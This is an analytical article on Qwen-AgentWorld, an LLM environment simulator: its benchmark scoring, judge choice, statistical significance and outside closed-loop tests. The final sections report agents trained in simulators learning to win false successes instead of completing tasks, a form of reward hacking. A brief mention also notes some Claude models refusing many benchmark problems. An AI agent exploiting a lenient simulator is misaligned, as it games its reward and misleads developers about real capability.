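| Quality | Nothing critical is missing, and the length is close to that of the real output |

The judge compares text more strictly when a simulator could have known it. Suppose an agent wrote `port=8080` to a file earlier in the session. The agent now displays the file, then prints the Python version, which hasn't come up before, and the date. The two predictions below are invented, but the standards in the last column come from Qwen's instructions for terminals.

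| Real output | Prediction A | Prediction B | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| `port=8080` | `port=8080` | `port=8000` | Must match exactly |
| `Python 3.10.12` | `Python 3.11.4` | `Python 3.11.4` | Must be plausible |
| `Tue Jun 9 14:02:11 UTC 2026` | `Tue Jun 9 14:05:40 UTC 2026` | `Tue Jun 9 14:05:40 UTC 2026` | Only format and range matter |

Prediction A deserves full marks, although two of its three lines differ from the real ones. Prediction B contradicts what the agent wrote. A judge might give it 5 for format, 2 for factuality, 2 for consistency, 4 for realism and 4 for quality, an average of 3.4. On the benchmark's 100-point scale that is 60, slightly more than the winning model's overall average. But an agent that relied on prediction B would connect to the wrong port. A prediction can get a middling score despite a decisive error because it can earn most of its marks for looking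 right.

The instructions vary by domain. For tool servers, names and error messages must match exactly, while live measurements may differ within reason. Qwen writes that a search prediction gets zero for factuality if it contradicts the reference answer, but the scale starts at 1 and the published search instructions contain no such rule.

The screen domains have stricter rules. The judge checks a list of details, including the active window, the typed text, open dialogs and the scroll position. If the main visible effect of the action is wrong, factuality and quality can't exceed 2. If factuality or consistency is 2 or lower, realism can't exceed 3. Quality here instead measures whether an agent relying on the prediction would go on to take the wrong step. If the wrong port had appeared in a terminal window on a simulated desktop, the marks might be 5, 2, 2, 3 and 2, or 45 out of 100 instead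 of 60. Desktop and terminal scores are therefore not directly comparable.

### From five marks to a score out of 100

Qwen's paper describes the conversion only as scaling the average mark to the range from 0 to 100. Dividing the average by 5 would make 20 the lowest possible score. Subtracting 1 before dividing by 4 would make it 0:

$$S = 100 \times \frac{\bar{m}-1}{4}$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the average of the marks. The published scores fit this formula better than dividing $\bar{m}$ by 5 and converting to a percentage, which can't give a score below 20. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 18.78 on search. Long and colleagues also ran the official scorer on 45 predictions from an employee-benefits portal and got figures such as 94.4 and 98.3 for single dimensions. With 45 marks, scores move in steps of 25/45, or 0.56 points, under the formula above, and in steps of 0.44 points under the alternative.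 Only the 0.56-point steps can produce 94.4 and 98.3.

The 35B model's scores during reinforcement learning seem too low for its final benchmark score of 56.39. They ended at 3.10 for consistency and 2.26 for factuality. In Qwen's comparison of judges, realism and quality scored lower than consistency. If that also holds for this model, reaching 56.39 would have required a format score of at least 4.7, which seems too high. Qwen may have measured the training curves on different problems or with a different judge.

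If the formula is right, the best result on the benchmark, 58.71, corresponds to an average mark of about 3.35 out of 5.

### Why GPT-5.2 is the judge

Qwen used a version of the Turing test to choose and instruct the judge. Each candidate judge was given a session's history, the agent's action, and two outputs in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. An optimiser agent rewrote the judge's instructions for each domain until the judge's accuracy was stable, much as Qwen had done for the simulator's prompts.

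This kind of test failed as a training reward because a judge can only guess when a prediction is as good as the real output. It is better suited to choosing a judge, because the guesses lower every candidate's accuracy by about the same amount and the candidate that detects subtle errors still scores highest.

Qwen then had three models, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, score the predictions of all 16 systems in the benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash gave the highest scores and GPT-5.2 the lowest, but all three ranked the systems similarly. Qwen chose GPT-5.2 as the judge because it had the best average accuracy in the Turing test, though the paper doesn't give the figures. Qwen's model card specifies the GPT-5.2 version dated 11 December 2025, so that later users can score with the same judge.

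Qwen measured the agreement between judges with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For each system, $d$ is the difference between its places in two judges' rankings, and $n$ is the number of systems, here 16. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The three pairs of judges had correlations between 0.92 and 0.99.

These figures are high, so the broad order doesn't depend on the choice of judge. But they are very weak evidence that the judges would rank the same system first. If two judges swapped only the top two systems, the correlation would still be 0.997. At 0.92, the two judges' rankings of a typical system differ by almost two places. Qwen doesn't publish the rankings from Gemini and Claude, so it's unclear whether its model would also have come first with them.

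All three judges also gave models their highest scores on format and consistency and their lowest on factuality. Averaging the five dimensions can hide how wide that gap is. In Long and colleagues' later test of website predictions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 92.8 for format and 37.6 for factuality.

### The June 2026 results

Qwen-AgentWorld-397B scored highest (58.71), followed by GPT-5.4 (58.25), Claude Opus 4.6 (57.80), Claude Opus 4.8 (56.59), the 35B world model (56.39) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (56.04). The best open-weight model from another company, Kimi K2.6, scored 53.42.

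Qwen's results for its larger model look less like a win when broken down by domain. The counts of tool-server and search predictions are estimates from published percentages.

| Domain | Predictions | Released Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | GPT-5.4 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP (tool servers) | about 286 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 70.1 | GPT-5.4, 70.1 |
| Search | about 458 | 30.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B, 37.8 |
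| Terminal | 354 | 55.3 | 57.7 | 53.7 | Claude Opus 4.8, 59.2 |
| Software engineering | 472 | 64.4 | 68.5 | 66.3 | Qwen-AgentWorld-397B, 68.5 |
| Android | 200 | 54.9 | 60.2 | 60.0 | Claude Opus 4.6, 61.7 |
| Web | 200 | 48.6 | 51.0 | 51.8 | Claude Opus 4.8, 54.7 |
| OS (desktop) | 200 | 60.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, 70.2 |

The model ranks first in two of the seven domains, search and software engineering, second on terminals and sixth on websites. It leads overall more because it has no bad domain than because it dominates any one. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, wins two domains but trails by more than eight points on search.

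Claude Opus 4.8 does worse overall than the older Opus 4.6 because of one domain, tool servers, where it scored 54.93 and Opus 4.6 scored 69.90. Over the other six domains, it is about a point ahead of Opus 4.6 and slightly behind Qwen's model. A 15-point drop between neighbouring versions suggests trouble with the task's format or instructions more than missing knowledge, but Qwen doesn't discuss the drop.

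No model reached 38 on search, where the score depends heavily on how much of the web a model has memorised.

Averaged over the three screen domains, the 397B model is fifth with 59.69. The two Claude Opus models lead with 61.12 and 60.93, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 60.38 and GPT-5.4 at 60.13. (Qwen's text puts GPT-5.4 ahead of Gemini and gives slightly different averages, which don't match its own domain scores.) Qwen attributes the gap to its competitors' training on images. That is possible, but all the models received the same text descriptions of screens, and Qwen reports no experiment separating the effect of training on images from other differences between the models.

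### Is a lead of 0.46 points significant?

Qwen writes in its paper's abstract that Qwen-AgentWorld "significantly outperforms existing frontier models". The model leads GPT-5.4 by 0.46 points out of 100, and Qwen reports no confidence interval.

Other data allow a rough estimate of one. When Long and colleagues compared different methods on the same AgentWorldBench problems, the standard errors of the differences ranged from about 0.7 to 1.6 points per domain. Assuming 1.1 points in each of the seven domains, the standard error of the overall average is

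$$\frac{1.1}{\sqrt{7}} \approx 0.42.$$

A 95% interval for the lead would then run from about −0.4 to 1.3 points, which includes zero. The interval should probably be wider, because Long and colleagues compared methods that used the same underlying model, and two different models are likely to differ more from one problem to the next. Their standard errors for single predictions also don't account for several predictions coming from the same session.

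The size of the lead also depends on how the scores are averaged. Qwen gives every domain equal weight, so 200 website predictions count as much as 472 in software engineering. If every prediction had equal weight instead, the 397B model would score about 57.8 and GPT-5.4 about 56.9, roughly doubling the lead. Qwen's printed average of 58.71 is also slightly off, because the seven domain scores average 58.76.

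The two models are therefore best described as tied. "Significantly" is fair for the lead over other companies' open-weight models, which are all at least five points behind, and over the Qwen models that had no world-model training.

World-model training raised the 397B model's score by 3.97 points over the released Qwen3.5 model of the same size, and the 35B model's by 8.66. Both gains are many times the estimated standard error. The larger model improved in every domain except tool servers, where its score stayed at 68. Almost half of the smaller model's total gain came from software engineering, where it rose by 18 points, and search, where it rose by 11.

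General progress in language models doesn't explain the gains either. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, a general-purpose model, scored 52.42, below the older Qwen3.5-397B at 54.74. Ordinary development of chat or agent models doesn't seem to reliably improve their ability to simulate environments.

The smaller model's result may be more useful to outsiders because its weights are public. After world-model training, it trailed the larger model by 2.3 points, down from 7.0, with less than a tenth of the parameters.

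### The checks by program

Qwen's separate evaluation with small pass-or-fail programs uses turns from the main test and covers three abilities:

- **Control** is obedience to a written instruction, such as making an installation fail with a particular conflict or withholding part of a tool's response.
- **Error handling** means returning a proper error when the agent does something invalid, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist.
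- **Long-context consistency** means remembering earlier changes, for example returning the new contents of a file that the agent edited many turns ago.

Search has no error-handling cases because its recorded sessions contain few predictable failures. Claude Opus 4.8 is missing from the published results. The table compares the judge's scores with the percentage of checks passed.

| Model | Judge, all domains | Programs, all domains | Judge, search | Programs, search |
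|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 58.71 | 67.12 | 37.82 | 58.95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.25 | 72.93 | 37.26 | 66.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.80 | 70.72 | 29.30 | 77.55 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 56.39 | 57.28 | 36.69 | 44.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.04 | 67.57 | 28.79 | 71.90 |
| Released Qwen3.5-397B | 54.74 | 60.04 | 30.81 | 63.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.57 | 66.22 | 30.21 | 61.45 |
| Released Qwen3.5-35B | 47.73 | 48.21 | 25.98 | 40.70 |

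In Qwen's own table, its 397B model places fourth in these checks, behind GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and, by less than half a point, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also places fourth on the screen domains (phones, websites and desktops), with an average of 71.8. Yet Qwen writes that the model places second in these checks and outperforms all other frontier models on the screen domains. The claim may be a garbled version of a result from a separate breakdown by ability, where the model ties with Gemini 3.1 Pro for second place on the screen domains.

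The checks do confirm that world-model training works. The 397B model's pass rate was 7.1 percentage points higher than the released Qwen3.5 model's, and the 35B model's was 9.1 points higher. A program that looks for an error code is harder to game than a judge, so the improvement did not come only from learning what judges score highly. The biggest gains include long-context consistency in software engineering, where the larger model rose from 31.7% to 57.1%, and error handling on Android, where the smaller one rose from 66.0% to 95.2%.

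Error handling improved least on tool servers, by 4.0 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger. One reason may be that Qwen left garbled requests out of the training data, though both models started with fairly high scores there.

Search is the exception. The 397B model passed 58.95% of the search checks, down from 63.50% for the released model. The pass rate fell from 59.8% to 56.1% on control and from 67.2% to 61.8% on long-context consistency, yet the judge's search score rose by seven points. Across the 15 models in both sets of results, the rank correlation between the judge's search scores and the program checks is zero. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, ranks third from last on one measure and third on the other.

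The most likely explanation is that the two tests measure different things. The judge's search score depends on the model's knowledge of what is on the web, while the programs check whether the model follows instructions and stays consistent. Following instructions and staying consistent matter at least as much to a developer who wants to train an agent on simulated search, because the simulator must withhold the answer until the agent has found it. On this evidence, the model with the highest search score on AgentWorldBench wouldn't be the obvious choice for training such an agent.

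The public 35B model also looks weaker here. It ranks fifth of 16 on the judge's scores but twelfth of 15 on the programs' scores, almost ten points behind the 397B version. World-model training made it slightly worse at following instructions in some domains. Its control score fell from 74.3% to 66.2% on websites and from 57.2% to 53.0% on Android, although it rose sharply on terminals, in software engineering and on desktops.

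Qwen kept only programs that agreed with the judge's labels, so the checks are less independent of the judge than they appear. This makes the disagreement over search more striking.

### How far to trust the benchmark

AgentWorldBench pairs every prediction with a real output, which makes it a better test than asking a model whether an output looks believable. The judge only has to check whether the two texts agree where they should, so it can score a prediction of what `make` prints for a given project without being able to predict that output itself. Qwen attributes the agreement between judges to this design, which is a plausible explanation. Long and colleagues adopted AgentWorldBench's judge and scoring rules for their own work, and *GlobeBench* (2026), a later benchmark for text simulators, describes it as the closest prior evaluation.

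But Qwen wrote the scoring scheme and trained its models on it, while GPT-5.4 and the Claude models received its conventions only in a prompt. Some of their deficit may therefore come from unfamiliarity with those conventions. Long and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-Sol's terminal score by almost ten points without training it, mainly by giving it reference material from 20 recorded sessions and a way to keep track of state. Its format score rose the most.

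The judge, GPT-5.2, may also be biased in the other direction, because it and GPT-5.4 both come from OpenAI. If GPT-5.2 favours its successor's style, the scores understate Qwen's lead. Publishing the full scores from the other two judges would show whether it does.

The more serious limitation is that AgentWorldBench tests one step at a time. Before each prediction, the model receives the true history, including everything the real environment returned. In an actual simulation, it would read its own earlier outputs instead. If a model invents a wrong file size at turn 3, AgentWorldBench penalises it only for that turn, because the history it receives at turn 4 has the correct size. In a simulation, the wrong size would stay in the history and could affect later turns for both the simulator and the agent practising in it.

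Small error rates add up quickly over a session. If a simulator makes a decisive error, such as giving the wrong port, in 1% of its predictions, and the errors are independent, a 50-turn session (the maximum in one of Qwen's experiments) has about a 60% chance of containing none. At an error rate of 5%, the chance falls to 8%. The benchmark's averages don't show how often decisive errors occur, because a prediction may score 60 for having harmless flaws throughout or for getting only the line the agent needs wrong.

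## Tests by other groups, and whether a simulated world stays consistent

AgentWorldBench tests only how well a model predicts single observations. A model that does this well can still produce a world that drifts once an agent acts in it for many turns. A closed-loop test can reveal this drift because the simulator has to continue from its own earlier outputs.

Several outside groups tested language-model simulators in 2026, some in a closed loop and others with stricter single-step tests. Only *GlobeBench* ran Qwen-AgentWorld, and it used its own problems. None of the groups re-ran Qwen's models on AgentWorldBench, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Qwen's published scores.

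### How errors accumulate

If a simulator makes independent mistakes in 2% of its predictions, about 45% of 30-step sessions contain at least one. If each mistake also persists in the simulated world, about 26% of all turns come at or after a mistake, compared with the 2% that a single-step test would measure.

If three quarters of the mistakes are harmless, such as a different process number, only 0.5% of predictions contain a mistake that matters, and 86% of 30-step sessions have no such mistakes.

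Corrections also stop the accumulation. An agent may overwrite a file that the simulator got wrong, or the operator may supply real outputs. If half of the sessions with a wrong world recover on each turn, the share of turns with a wrong world levels off just below 4%. But a simulator running alone reads only its own text, so it rarely gets a correction from outside.

### Replaying simulated actions in the real environment

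In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues measured drift by having an agent attempt each task twice, once in the real environment and once in the simulator. They then replayed the actions from the simulated attempt in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the success rate of the agent's original attempts in the real environment. A ratio near 1 means the replays succeeded about as often as those original attempts.

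The table gives the results for their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter simulator. The ratio is averaged over seven agents. SciWorld is a text game about school science experiments, and TextWorld generates text adventures.

| Environment | Single steps predicted exactly | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 0.67 |

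Single-step accuracy predicts the ratio poorly. At the single-step accuracy measured in TextWorld, only about 3% of ten-step sessions would be free of inexact predictions, yet the agents kept 92% of their success. Many of the inexact predictions described the same situation in different words. WebShop has fewer inexact predictions, but they more often concern which products a search returns. When Li and colleagues started sessions with real search results, the ratio for an agent based on GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

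The ratio also depends on the agent. In SciWorld, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini, a weak agent, was 0.49 when the simulator was trained only on GPT-4o's sessions and 0.81 when it was trained on sessions from four different agents. Weak agents take odd actions that are rare in a simulator's training data. This matters for reinforcement learning because an agent is weakest at the start.

A high ratio can also be misleading, because it compares the number of tasks solved without checking whether they are the same tasks. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same simulator on 200 WebShop tasks with a small agent, Qwen3-8B. The agent solved 29 tasks in the real shop and its replayed actions solved 24, a ratio of 0.83, but only 10 tasks were solved both times. The researchers therefore prefer a pairwise ratio, the share of tasks solved in the real shop that the replayed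 actions also solve. In this test it was 0.34.

### A simulator that records the state

Long and colleagues tried to reduce drift without training a model. Their system, Trace2Env, adds a record of the current session's state to the worldbook of formats, examples and rules. After each action, a language model uses the record, the worldbook and the earlier turns to generate the text to return and a list of proposed changes to the record. Software checks these changes against the rules before saving them. If the agent deletes `report.txt`, the record lists the file as deleted, so trying to display it later should produce an error.

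The system also has to keep sessions separate. A recording from another session can show how a terminal phrases a missing-file error, but it isn't evidence that a particular file exists in the current session. The model therefore labels each retrieved example as supporting evidence, as uncertain, or as useful only for its format.

The researchers compared Trace2Env with ordinary prompting on four AgentWorldBench domains, using two newer general-purpose models and the judge Qwen chose. The first row repeats Qwen's own figures from June.

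| Simulator | Terminal | Software engineering | Android | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 57.7 | 68.5 | 60.2 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 55.8 | 65.9 | 62.8 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol with Trace2Env | 65.4 | 70.6 | 65.1 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, prompted | 60.7 | 63.5 | 57.3 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with Trace2Env | 64.1 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 57.9 |

With plain prompting, the newer models score about the same as Qwen's specialised one, averaging 59.7 and 58.5 against its 59.4. With Trace2Env, they score at least five points higher than Qwen's model. The scores come from separate runs, so small differences mean little, but a gap this large suggests that good reference material can substitute for a lot of specialised training.

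Some of the advantage comes from recordings that closely resemble the test. The worldbook and state record added 17.9 points for GPT-5.6-Sol on the 42 terminal predictions whose tasks also appeared in the recordings, but only 3.7 points on the other 312. Trace2Env is also slower and more expensive. It made five model calls per terminal prediction, which cost about $0.19 instead of $0.04.

The closed-loop results differ far more than these scores. Long and colleagues used the replay test on 100 ALFWorld tasks and 40 SciWorld tasks.

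| Environment | Simulator | Success in reality | Success in simulation | Success on replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld | Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld | Prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld | Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

In ALFWorld, the agent did best in the simulator that was almost useless. One session shows how this happened. The agent tried to put down a tissue box with the command `put`, which the real game doesn't accept. The prompted model reported success and stayed consistent with that afterward, so the agent finished a task that it had failed in the real game. Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would happen. The agent then asked for help, learned that the right command was `move`, and recovered.

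Mistakes like this are correlated across sessions, because a simulator with a wrong rule about a common command will repeat the mistake each time the rule applies. This probably explains much of the fall from 97% to 3%. The SciWorld result is weaker evidence for Trace2Env, since the difference on replay is only six tasks.

### Correct text can hide a wrong state

The text returned to an agent often shows little of what an action changed. If an agent books the last seat on a flight, a simulator might correctly print "Booking confirmed" but fail to reduce the number of free seats to zero, so that a second booking also succeeds. AgentWorldBench would score the confirmation highly, and the error would show up only if a later prediction depended on the seat count.

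*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. Each model received the tool's code and the complete data as it stood before the call, and had to predict the returned text and every change to the data. The benchmark scored these two predictions separately against the results of running the code.

When a call changed nothing, all seven models almost always left the data alone. When a call did change something, they got the resulting data exactly right only 10% to 23% of the time. The best was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the general model from which Qwen developed its larger simulator, which predicted the data exactly on 23% of these calls and the text exactly on 64%. For four of the models, when at least three fields should have changed and the predicted data were wrong, the text was still perfect in 50% to 64% of cases, so an agent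 would have had no sign of the error.

The low scores overstate the problem somewhat. A single wrong field counts as failure, and some fields contain clock times that no model could predict. The researchers also ran the seven models without written reasoning, whereas Qwen-AgentWorld reasons before it answers. But their test was easier than Qwen-AgentWorld's usual job in one way, because the models received the current state and didn't have to reconstruct it from a long history.

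Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the task. It got the data right in 45.3% of all 400 cases, against 42.3% for the best general model, but still failed almost every time when five or more fields had to change. Qwen-AgentWorld can't take this test as it stands, because it writes only observations and doesn't list changes to a state.

### GlobeBench and the result for Qwen-AgentWorld

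*GlobeBench*, which Patronus AI released in October 2026, has 1,632 problems from code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. In each, the model receives a session's history and a final action. The researchers got the correct response by running that action on fixed software.

A prediction passes this test only if the whole response is right, whereas AgentWorldBench allows partial credit. Programs decide the clear cases and a language model judges the rest. Each problem targets one of 19 skills, such as enforcing a quota or returning a value the agent stored earlier, so a failure is easier to interpret than a low average over five general criteria.

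GPT-6 Astra came first among 20 models with 49.6%, far ahead of Grok 4.6 with 28.1%. Qwen-AgentWorld-35B came 15th with 14.5%. The only other specialised simulator, Patronus AI's own Digital World Model, scored 5.2%. Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly tied with the 35B model on AgentWorldBench but scored 20.0% here. Refusals counted as failures, which lowered the rankings of some other Claude models that refused many of the problems.

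This is a poor result for a model designed to simulate environments, but it doesn't show whether Qwen's world-model training helped, because the researchers tested neither the 397B version nor the model from which Qwen trained the 35B version. In addition, most of the competitors are large general-purpose models, which ran at high reasoning settings.

Qwen-AgentWorld's weakest area relative to the other models was failing exactly when the real system would fail. It passed 11 of the 112 problems that test this, while the median general-purpose model passed about 61. The correct response is an error in 98 of the 112. Qwen's own program checks had found better error handling after training, especially on Android. The benchmark's creators invented some of its error formats, so unfamiliar formats may explain part of the gap.

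The headline finding about side effects needs more caution. Average success was 43.5% when the final action changed nothing and 5.1% when it also changed things that the action didn't name. But nearly all the problems in the second group are long audits, which the researchers put there by design. Success was 52% on the 24 problems in that group that were labeled by comparing the software's state before and after the action. A similar drop for problems that depend on events more than 40 turns back disappeared when the researchers compared problems built from the same template.

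The audits are hard because they require a model to track a hidden state. In one, a number that determines a resource's permissions takes 49 values over 720 turns, and the environment never prints it. GPT-6 Astra worked out the final value, 89. Grok 4.6 arrived at 262, and as with the tissue box, its answer was consistent with an incorrect state. It applied the rules correctly to 262 and denied a request that the real system allowed.

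Every problem starts from a true history, so the benchmark doesn't measure how a simulator's own errors accumulate.

### Keeping a world running over many rounds

*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well eight models maintain a world over many rounds. The model receives part of a story, such as a courier delivering a card that opens a gate, and uses tools to update the world to match. Separate software stores the world's state, so the model doesn't have to remember it. A language-model judge identifies which events took place, and programs check whether they happened in the right order and for the right reasons.

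Scores declined over the rounds at every level of difficulty. Qwen3.8-Max, the best model, completed 94% of the required items in the first round of the easiest level and 77% in the last round of the hardest. The models did worst on cause and effect, satisfying only 36% of the causal requirements on average on the hardest level, where they had to build most of the world themselves. For example, the gate might be open at the end even though no one had handed over the card. A stored state therefore prevents forgetting but doesn't ensure that the model makes the right changes.

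In another part of the study, models predicted how a world would develop, and a program compared each predicted change with the true one. The score, called F1, ranges from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed and invented changes. When the models had only rough descriptions of the rules and no feedback, it fell from 0.27 at the start to 0.04 at the end. When they chose actions and saw the true result after each one, it fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. The two settings differ in more than feedback, but the pattern fits the arithmetic for corrected errors. A stand-alone simulator, like the models in the first setting, gets no feedback. Chen and colleagues didn't test Qwen-AgentWorld.

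### Judging a simulation by what the agent does

Agents don't need every detail of an observation. Huang and colleagues therefore define accuracy by the agent's behaviour. A simulated observation $\hat{o}$ is as good as the real one, $o$, if the agent would respond to both in the same way:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid h, \hat{o}) = \pi(\cdot \mid h, o)$$

Here $h$ is the history and $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible next action. Developers often can't see all these probabilities, so the researchers use a substitute. They take the action $a^*$ that came next in a real recording and ask a fixed reference model how likely it is after each version of the observation:

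$$R = -\left|\,\bar{\ell}(a^* \mid h, \hat{o}) - \bar{\ell}(a^* \mid h, o)\,\right|$$

$\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token. Suppose the recorded action is a click on "Buy now", and $\bar{\ell}$ is −0.2 after the real page and −2.3 after a simulated page that lacks the product. The reward is then −2.1, while a perfect match would give 0. A simulated page that made the purchase more obvious than the real page does would also reduce the reward, which discourages simulators that are too easy.

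To compare this measure with others, the researchers damaged shop pages in two ways, removing either the product the agent needed or only irrelevant ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, a GPT-4o judge gave the pages without the needed product 0.82 and the others 0.47, because the former kept most of their text. The behavioural measure reversed the ranking, with scores of 0.10 and 0.76. AgentWorldBench's judge could make the same mistake in text domains, although its rules for screens penalise errors that would lead an agent to take the wrong step.

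Huang and colleagues then used the measure as a reward to train the WebShop simulator further. The pairwise ratio rose from 0.34 to 0.48 for the Qwen3-8B agent and from 0.76 to 0.84 for GPT-4o, but hardly changed for GPT-5. In TextWorld, the original simulator had credited a very weak agent with solving 42.5% of tasks that its actions didn't solve in reality. After training, the figure fell to 9.5%.

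The reference model was also Qwen3-8B, and the gain for that agent mostly or entirely disappeared when models from other companies replaced it as the reference. The reward also depends only on the next action. A wrong account balance may not affect the agent's next click but could ruin a payment ten turns later, so the state must still be correct even when behavioural accuracy is high at each step.

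### Which accuracy suits which use

Single-step accuracy is the right measure for checking one action before an agent takes it, provided the score gives most weight to details that affect the decision. The earlier steps took place in the real environment, so simulation errors can't accumulate from them. AgentWorldBench comes closest to this use.

Training an agent through whole simulated sessions also requires a world that stays correct. A developer should test this by replaying the agent's actions in the real environment, using the pairwise ratio, and including weak agents. If the developer can access the real state, checking it directly will find errors that don't appear in the returned text. None of these groups ran Qwen-AgentWorld in a closed loop, so neither its AgentWorldBench score nor its *GlobeBench* result shows how long its worlds stay correct.

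When a simulator is used to measure how good an agent is, each simulated success should also be a real one. The prompted ALFWorld simulator gave an overall success rate of 97%, close to the real rate of 93%, but nearly all of its successes were false.

An invented world, such as Qwen's Mars colony, has no real counterpart in which to replay anything, so matching real text is the wrong standard. A developer has to check whether the simulator followed its instructions and stayed consistent with its earlier outputs to the agent.

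## Training agents inside simulated environments

One use of a world model is to train a separate agent inside it by reinforcement learning. Qwen calls this Sim RL, and calls the same training against a live system Real RL.

### One round of Sim RL

Suppose developers want an agent to get better at office chores. One round of training works like this:

1. The developers write a task, which consists of a request and a starting situation. The request might be to move Thursday's budget review to Friday and tell everyone who is coming. The starting situation lists the calendar, the contacts and the messages. The agent sees only the request.
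2. The simulator receives the starting situation in its system prompt, along with any instructions about how to behave.
3. The agent acts, for example by opening the calendar, and the simulator writes the result. They take turns until the agent finishes or runs out of turns.
4. A verifier scores the finished session. Here it would check that the meeting is on Friday and that every participant got a message.
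5. The agent attempts the same task several times. Training then makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely and the behaviour in the worse ones less likely.

Qwen doesn't name the algorithm it used for the last step. Several related studies used GRPO, the predecessor of GSPO. Like GSPO, it scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If the simulator wrongly reports a third success, the advantage of that failed attempt rises from −0.58 to 1.29, so training encourages a method that doesn't work. The advantage of each real success drops from 1.73 to 1.29, so the agent learns less from them.

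Scoring is harder in simulation than on a real computer, where a program can look up the meeting in the calendar. Qwen-AgentWorld doesn't store a calendar, so the verifier has to judge from text. If the simulator printed "Meeting moved" after an invalid command, the verifier might count the task as a success. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), which replaces slow program runs with a language model's predictions, describes the consequence in general terms. Training normally raises the expected real score $\mathbb{E}[r(\tau)]$ of a session $\tau$, but training with a simulator raises the expected predicted score $\mathbb{E}[\hat r(\tau)]$, so the agent benefits only as far as the two scores agree.

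### Simia and DreamGym

Two systems from November 2025 had already trained agents this way. One is Simia, presented in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025). It uses OpenAI's general-purpose model o4-mini to simulate the environment. The model's prompt contains the tool descriptions, one sample session and the history so far. At the end, o4-mini also evaluates whether the agent succeeded.

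The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on office tasks that involve one application, then tested it on tasks that need two or three. Before reinforcement learning it solved 57.8% of the two-application tasks and 27.3% of the three-application tasks. Training in the real software raised these rates to 60.8% and 28.6%, and training in the simulation raised them to 64.7% and 34.5%.

Li and colleagues explain this surprising result with an example. When an action failed, the real software returned a short, fixed message. The simulator's message gave the reason, for instance that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, so the agent could correct its mistake and earn the reward. Training in the simulator may therefore have worked better partly because the simulator was less realistic.

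For DreamGym, described in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on recorded sessions to act as the simulator. The model reasons about an action, then predicts the next state and the reward. Before each prediction, the system looks up similar past sessions. It also writes new variants of tasks that the agent solves about half the time, because the agent learns most from a mix of successes and failures.

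The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent trained with GRPO. WebArena tests agents on realistic websites that are hard to reset between attempts.

| Training | Real interactions | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 66.1% | 79.8% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 68.3% | 71.0% | 12.7% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 72.1% | 82.4% | 11.2% |

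The zero doesn't count the recordings used to train the simulator.

Chen and colleagues describe simulated training as on a par with real training in WebShop and ALFWorld. Across three agents and two algorithms, however, simulated training did worse in 10 of 12 comparisons and scored 3.7 points lower on average across all 12. With 5,000 real interactions added afterwards, it did better than ordinary real training in nine of the 12, by an average of 3.7 points, using a sixteenth as much real data. On WebArena, DreamGym roughly doubled a very low success rate. The paper's text mentions success rates above 30% there, but its results range from 9.1% to 14.5%.

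### Hallucination drift

As an agent learns, it tries things that earlier agents didn't, and reaches situations that are missing from the simulator's training data. The simulator still produces responses, but they may not resemble those of any real environment. Li and colleagues call this hallucination drift in their survey of text simulators. A fixed test such as AgentWorldBench can't detect it, because the test contains only situations that earlier agents reached.

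Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. If it is easier to get the simulator to report a success than to achieve one, training will favour the easier route. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues at Ant Group (2026) trained a shopping agent in the WebShop simulator from *From Word to World*, then replayed its actions in the real shop program. False successes, where the simulator reported a correct purchase but the real program didn't, rose from 37 of 1,024 sessions after 30 updates to 131 after 75. False failures stayed between 8 and 12.

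Part of this rise may occur simply because a better agent completes more purchases, so the simulator has more chances to approve a wrong one. The effect on training is the same either way, because each false success rewards a mistake.

One remedy is to connect the simulator to a database or restrict it to outputs that software can check. Another is to keep training the simulator as the agent improves, as DynaWeb, a system for web agents, does. Qwen-AgentWorld lists such joint training as future work.

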